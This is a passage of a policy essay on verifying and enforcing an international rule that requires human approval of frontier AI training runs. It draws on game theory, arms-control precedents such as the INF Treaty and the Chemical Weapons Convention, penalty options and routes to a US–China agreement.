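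Deterrence can also weaken over time. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a secret project that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's model, if compute doubles every six months, a follower needs 12 months to overtake a paused leader if it starts cheating when the agreement begins, but only 5.7 months if it starts two years later. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to its members. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to nearly 32 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months from the start, so an agreement wouldn't be worth starting at the original monitoring cost. The problem should be less severe under human checkpoints, because the leader keeps advancing while the cheat tries to catch up.

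In the assurance game, a state prefers to comply if it is confident enough that its rival is complying. With the payoffs in the table, it should keep the rule if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the rival is keeping it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses payoffs that favor restraint much more strongly. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which supports the paper's argument that verification can be far from perfect. Even if the race is an assurance game, how reliable verification must be therefore depends on the payoffs.

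False alarms are especially harmful in this game, because a state that wrongly believes its rival has cheated will start racing. A treaty on human checkpoints would produce many small breaches, like the repair a reviewer signed 35 minutes late in the imaginary inspection. The treaty should specify in advance which breaches justify a response and which only require an explanation.

Verification cannot guarantee cooperation in either game. If two states each expect the other to race, both will race, even if both would prefer restraint. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) similarly finds that when the perceived costs exceed the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, but competitors may still accelerate.

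### Four precedents

| Agreement | What it limited | How states checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Inspections on site for 13 years | The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
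| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Declarations, routine inspections and a right to demand short-notice "challenge" inspections | Members finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023. No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly ran a programme with tens of thousands of staff |
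| US–Chinese affirmation, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons, which should stay with people | No inspections | Neither side has publicly accused the other of a breach, and neither has a way to look for one |

The missile treaty shows that bitter rivals can accept inspectors. Scher and colleagues describe how inspectors at former missile factories could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles at the gate but not enter the site. That worked because a missile is large and has to leave the factory. Inspectors of human checkpoints would need to go inside, because a training run never leaves the building. The missile inspections ended in 2001, and the treaty collapsed over a missile that Russia tested after that. Russia denied the breach, and no independent body had the power to rule on it.

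The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best model for verifying a human checkpoint rule, because its inspectors routinely visit private companies that handle dangerous materials for legitimate reasons. But its members have never used their right to demand a challenge inspection of another member, and states might be similarly reluctant under a checkpoint rule. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish and may face a demand in return. Suspicion has evidently not been enough to prompt a demand, even though investigators found that Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention.

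The institute's draft treaty on superintelligence would make such inspections even harder to obtain. Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. Scher and colleagues would instead require consensus from a council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The Convention's voting rule is clearly better for human checkpoints.

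The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen without inspections. The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme after signing, and other countries learned the programme's true size mainly from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. This supports paying attention to whistleblowers, but these scientists came forward more than a decade after the treaty took effect, and an AI project would probably take less time than that.

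The terms of the nuclear affirmation are the closest to a human checkpoint rule, because both leave the capability unrestricted and reserve a decision for people. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and Nobel laureates meeting in Rome in July 2026 called for a treaty on the subject, as Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

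The two presidents' affirmation of human control over nuclear launches is useful as diplomatic wording, but it provides almost no evidence that rivals would keep a similar promise that slowed their own research. Neither president wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so each has good reason to keep the nuclear promise even if the other breaks it. A human checkpoint delays a laboratory with every generation of models, and the temptation to skip it grows as the research speeds up. A decision to launch is also a single, recognisable event, whereas a laboratory can divide a change in training methods into many small ones.

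### What could happen to a state that cheats

The simplest penalty is to suspend the same duty that the other side has broken. If China started a large run without approval, the United States could let its own laboratories do the same. This response needs nobody's permission and takes effect at once. But it also speeds up the research the treaty is meant to control, so it should be limited, perhaps to one run or to shorter reviews until inspectors have seen the missing records.

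The draft treaty's procedure is more formal. Under Article XI, an accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can then demand more monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the draft states that the council acts by unanimous consensus, so the United States or China could again block a decision if accused.

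Cutting off the supply of chips would hurt more. Article VI of the draft lets members trade AI chips among themselves but normally bars sales to outsiders, which rewards states for joining and punishes them for leaving. The threat works only against a state that still receives chips, however. If the United States tightened export controls as IFP recommends, it would have less to withhold from China later. China would also want comparable leverage over the United States before accepting such a penalty.

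Sanctions have a mixed record. The UN Security Council lifted most of its sanctions on Iran after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, but sanctions on North Korea did not stop it from building nuclear weapons. Neither case is a good guide to a dispute between the United States and China, because each can veto Security Council sanctions against itself.

A state could also withdraw openly. Article XV of the draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. A great power that had decided to race would be unlikely to do so. Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries. Either would be a lot to demand for a rule requiring human sign-off, since the same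 chips may serve hospitals and banks.

Article XII goes furthest. If a member has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, it may act against them, even if they have not joined. Sanctions and diplomacy should normally come first, but as a last resort the member may sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware. It must limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended. The council reviews the action afterwards, and the other members promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation.

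Scher and colleagues argue that spelling this out strengthens deterrence and makes abuse less likely. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have them, and it is hard to believe that either would accept the destruction of one of its data centres because it had signed Article XII.

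Katzke and Futerman describe how a state that expects its rival's AI to undermine its nuclear deterrent may gamble on a limited strike, hoping that the war stays limited. A false alarm from an inspection could lead to the same gamble. A treaty on human checkpoints should not provide for the use of force. A missing signature is very weak evidence that anyone is about to build superintelligence, and states would keep whatever right of self-defence they already have.

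If force is out of the question, the penalties that could work against a great power are mostly reciprocal, so they work only while that power still values the agreement.

### Routes to an agreement

A deal between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers while involving only two governments. Scher and colleagues estimate that without wider enforcement, the next closest country would catch up in perhaps two years, so other states would have to join fairly soon. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) doubts that China would take part. He thinks it has shown some interest in safeguards, but largely to reduce the American advantage. A government with that motive might still accept human checkpoints, because a fixed wait for approval slows the faster side more.

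A coalition could start without the United States or China. The governments behind the Norwegian and Finnish call include the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Such countries could in principle sell only to states that required human approval, but they would be threatening two much larger powers, and many of them depend on the United States for their defence. A coalition would probably be more useful for drafting a common standard and supplying inspectors whom both sides could accept.

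Matching national laws would be faster to adopt than a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev announced parallel withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons eight days apart, without a treaty. The United States and China could each require human approval at home, with a clause that suspended the requirement if the other country repealed its law. An American law would also avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. But matching laws alone would not give either country a right to inspect the other. The 1991 withdrawals had the same weakness, as does the biological weapons treaty, whereas the chemical weapons treaty provides for inspections.

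The remaining option is to build an agreement in stages. MIRI suggests beginning with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, while each country tracks its own chips. The two governments would then set up secure channels, disclose information about their most important AI systems and notify each other of major training runs. Limits and joint tests of verification would follow, and then a formal treaty.

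Human checkpoints would fit easily into this sequence, starting with the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September. Notice of a training run could first include the names of the people who approved it, then a fingerprint of the approved files, and eventually an invitation to inspect them. Each step would give the other side some evidence before it had to risk more. This staged approach suits an assurance game, where the main thing states lack is confidence that the other will cooperate. It would be less reliable in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state could collect the other's information for years and then refuse the first inspection that mattered.

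### Whether an agreement would come too late

Anthropic's objection that arms-control systems took decades to build applies to all of these routes. Goldstein adds that new models appear every four months on average. The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles lasted from 1981 to 1987, with a break of more than a year. At four months per model, those six years would cover 18 generations.

Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a severe threat can lead rivals to cooperate deeply and relatively quickly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the partial nuclear test ban less than ten months after the crisis, but their diplomats had been discussing a ban since 1958. Similarly, governments could more easily use an AI crisis to secure a commitment if they already had an agreed text and tested inspection methods.

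States could start with a narrow rule, under which each government would confirm that named people had approved every large training run for a new frontier model, and had approved the resulting model before it did any research. Katzke and Futerman make a related case for a treaty that covers only superintelligence projects. They argue that controls on AI in general would fail because military and civilian uses look alike and inspectors would learn too many secrets. A rule on new frontier models would likewise involve only a few laboratories and perhaps a few dozen decisions a year.

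The narrow rule would miss improvements that don't require a new model, such as those to the hypothetical model A. Outsiders can check a training run much more easily than the use of a finished model, so the first inspections should focus on training runs and leave use to national regulators.

The rule would also need frequent revision. Under the draft treaty, members would hold a review conference every three years, or once every nine generations of models at the present pace. For a rule on successor models, a review every six months would be more sensible. The first review would be devoted to whether each side would let the other's inspectors open an approval file.
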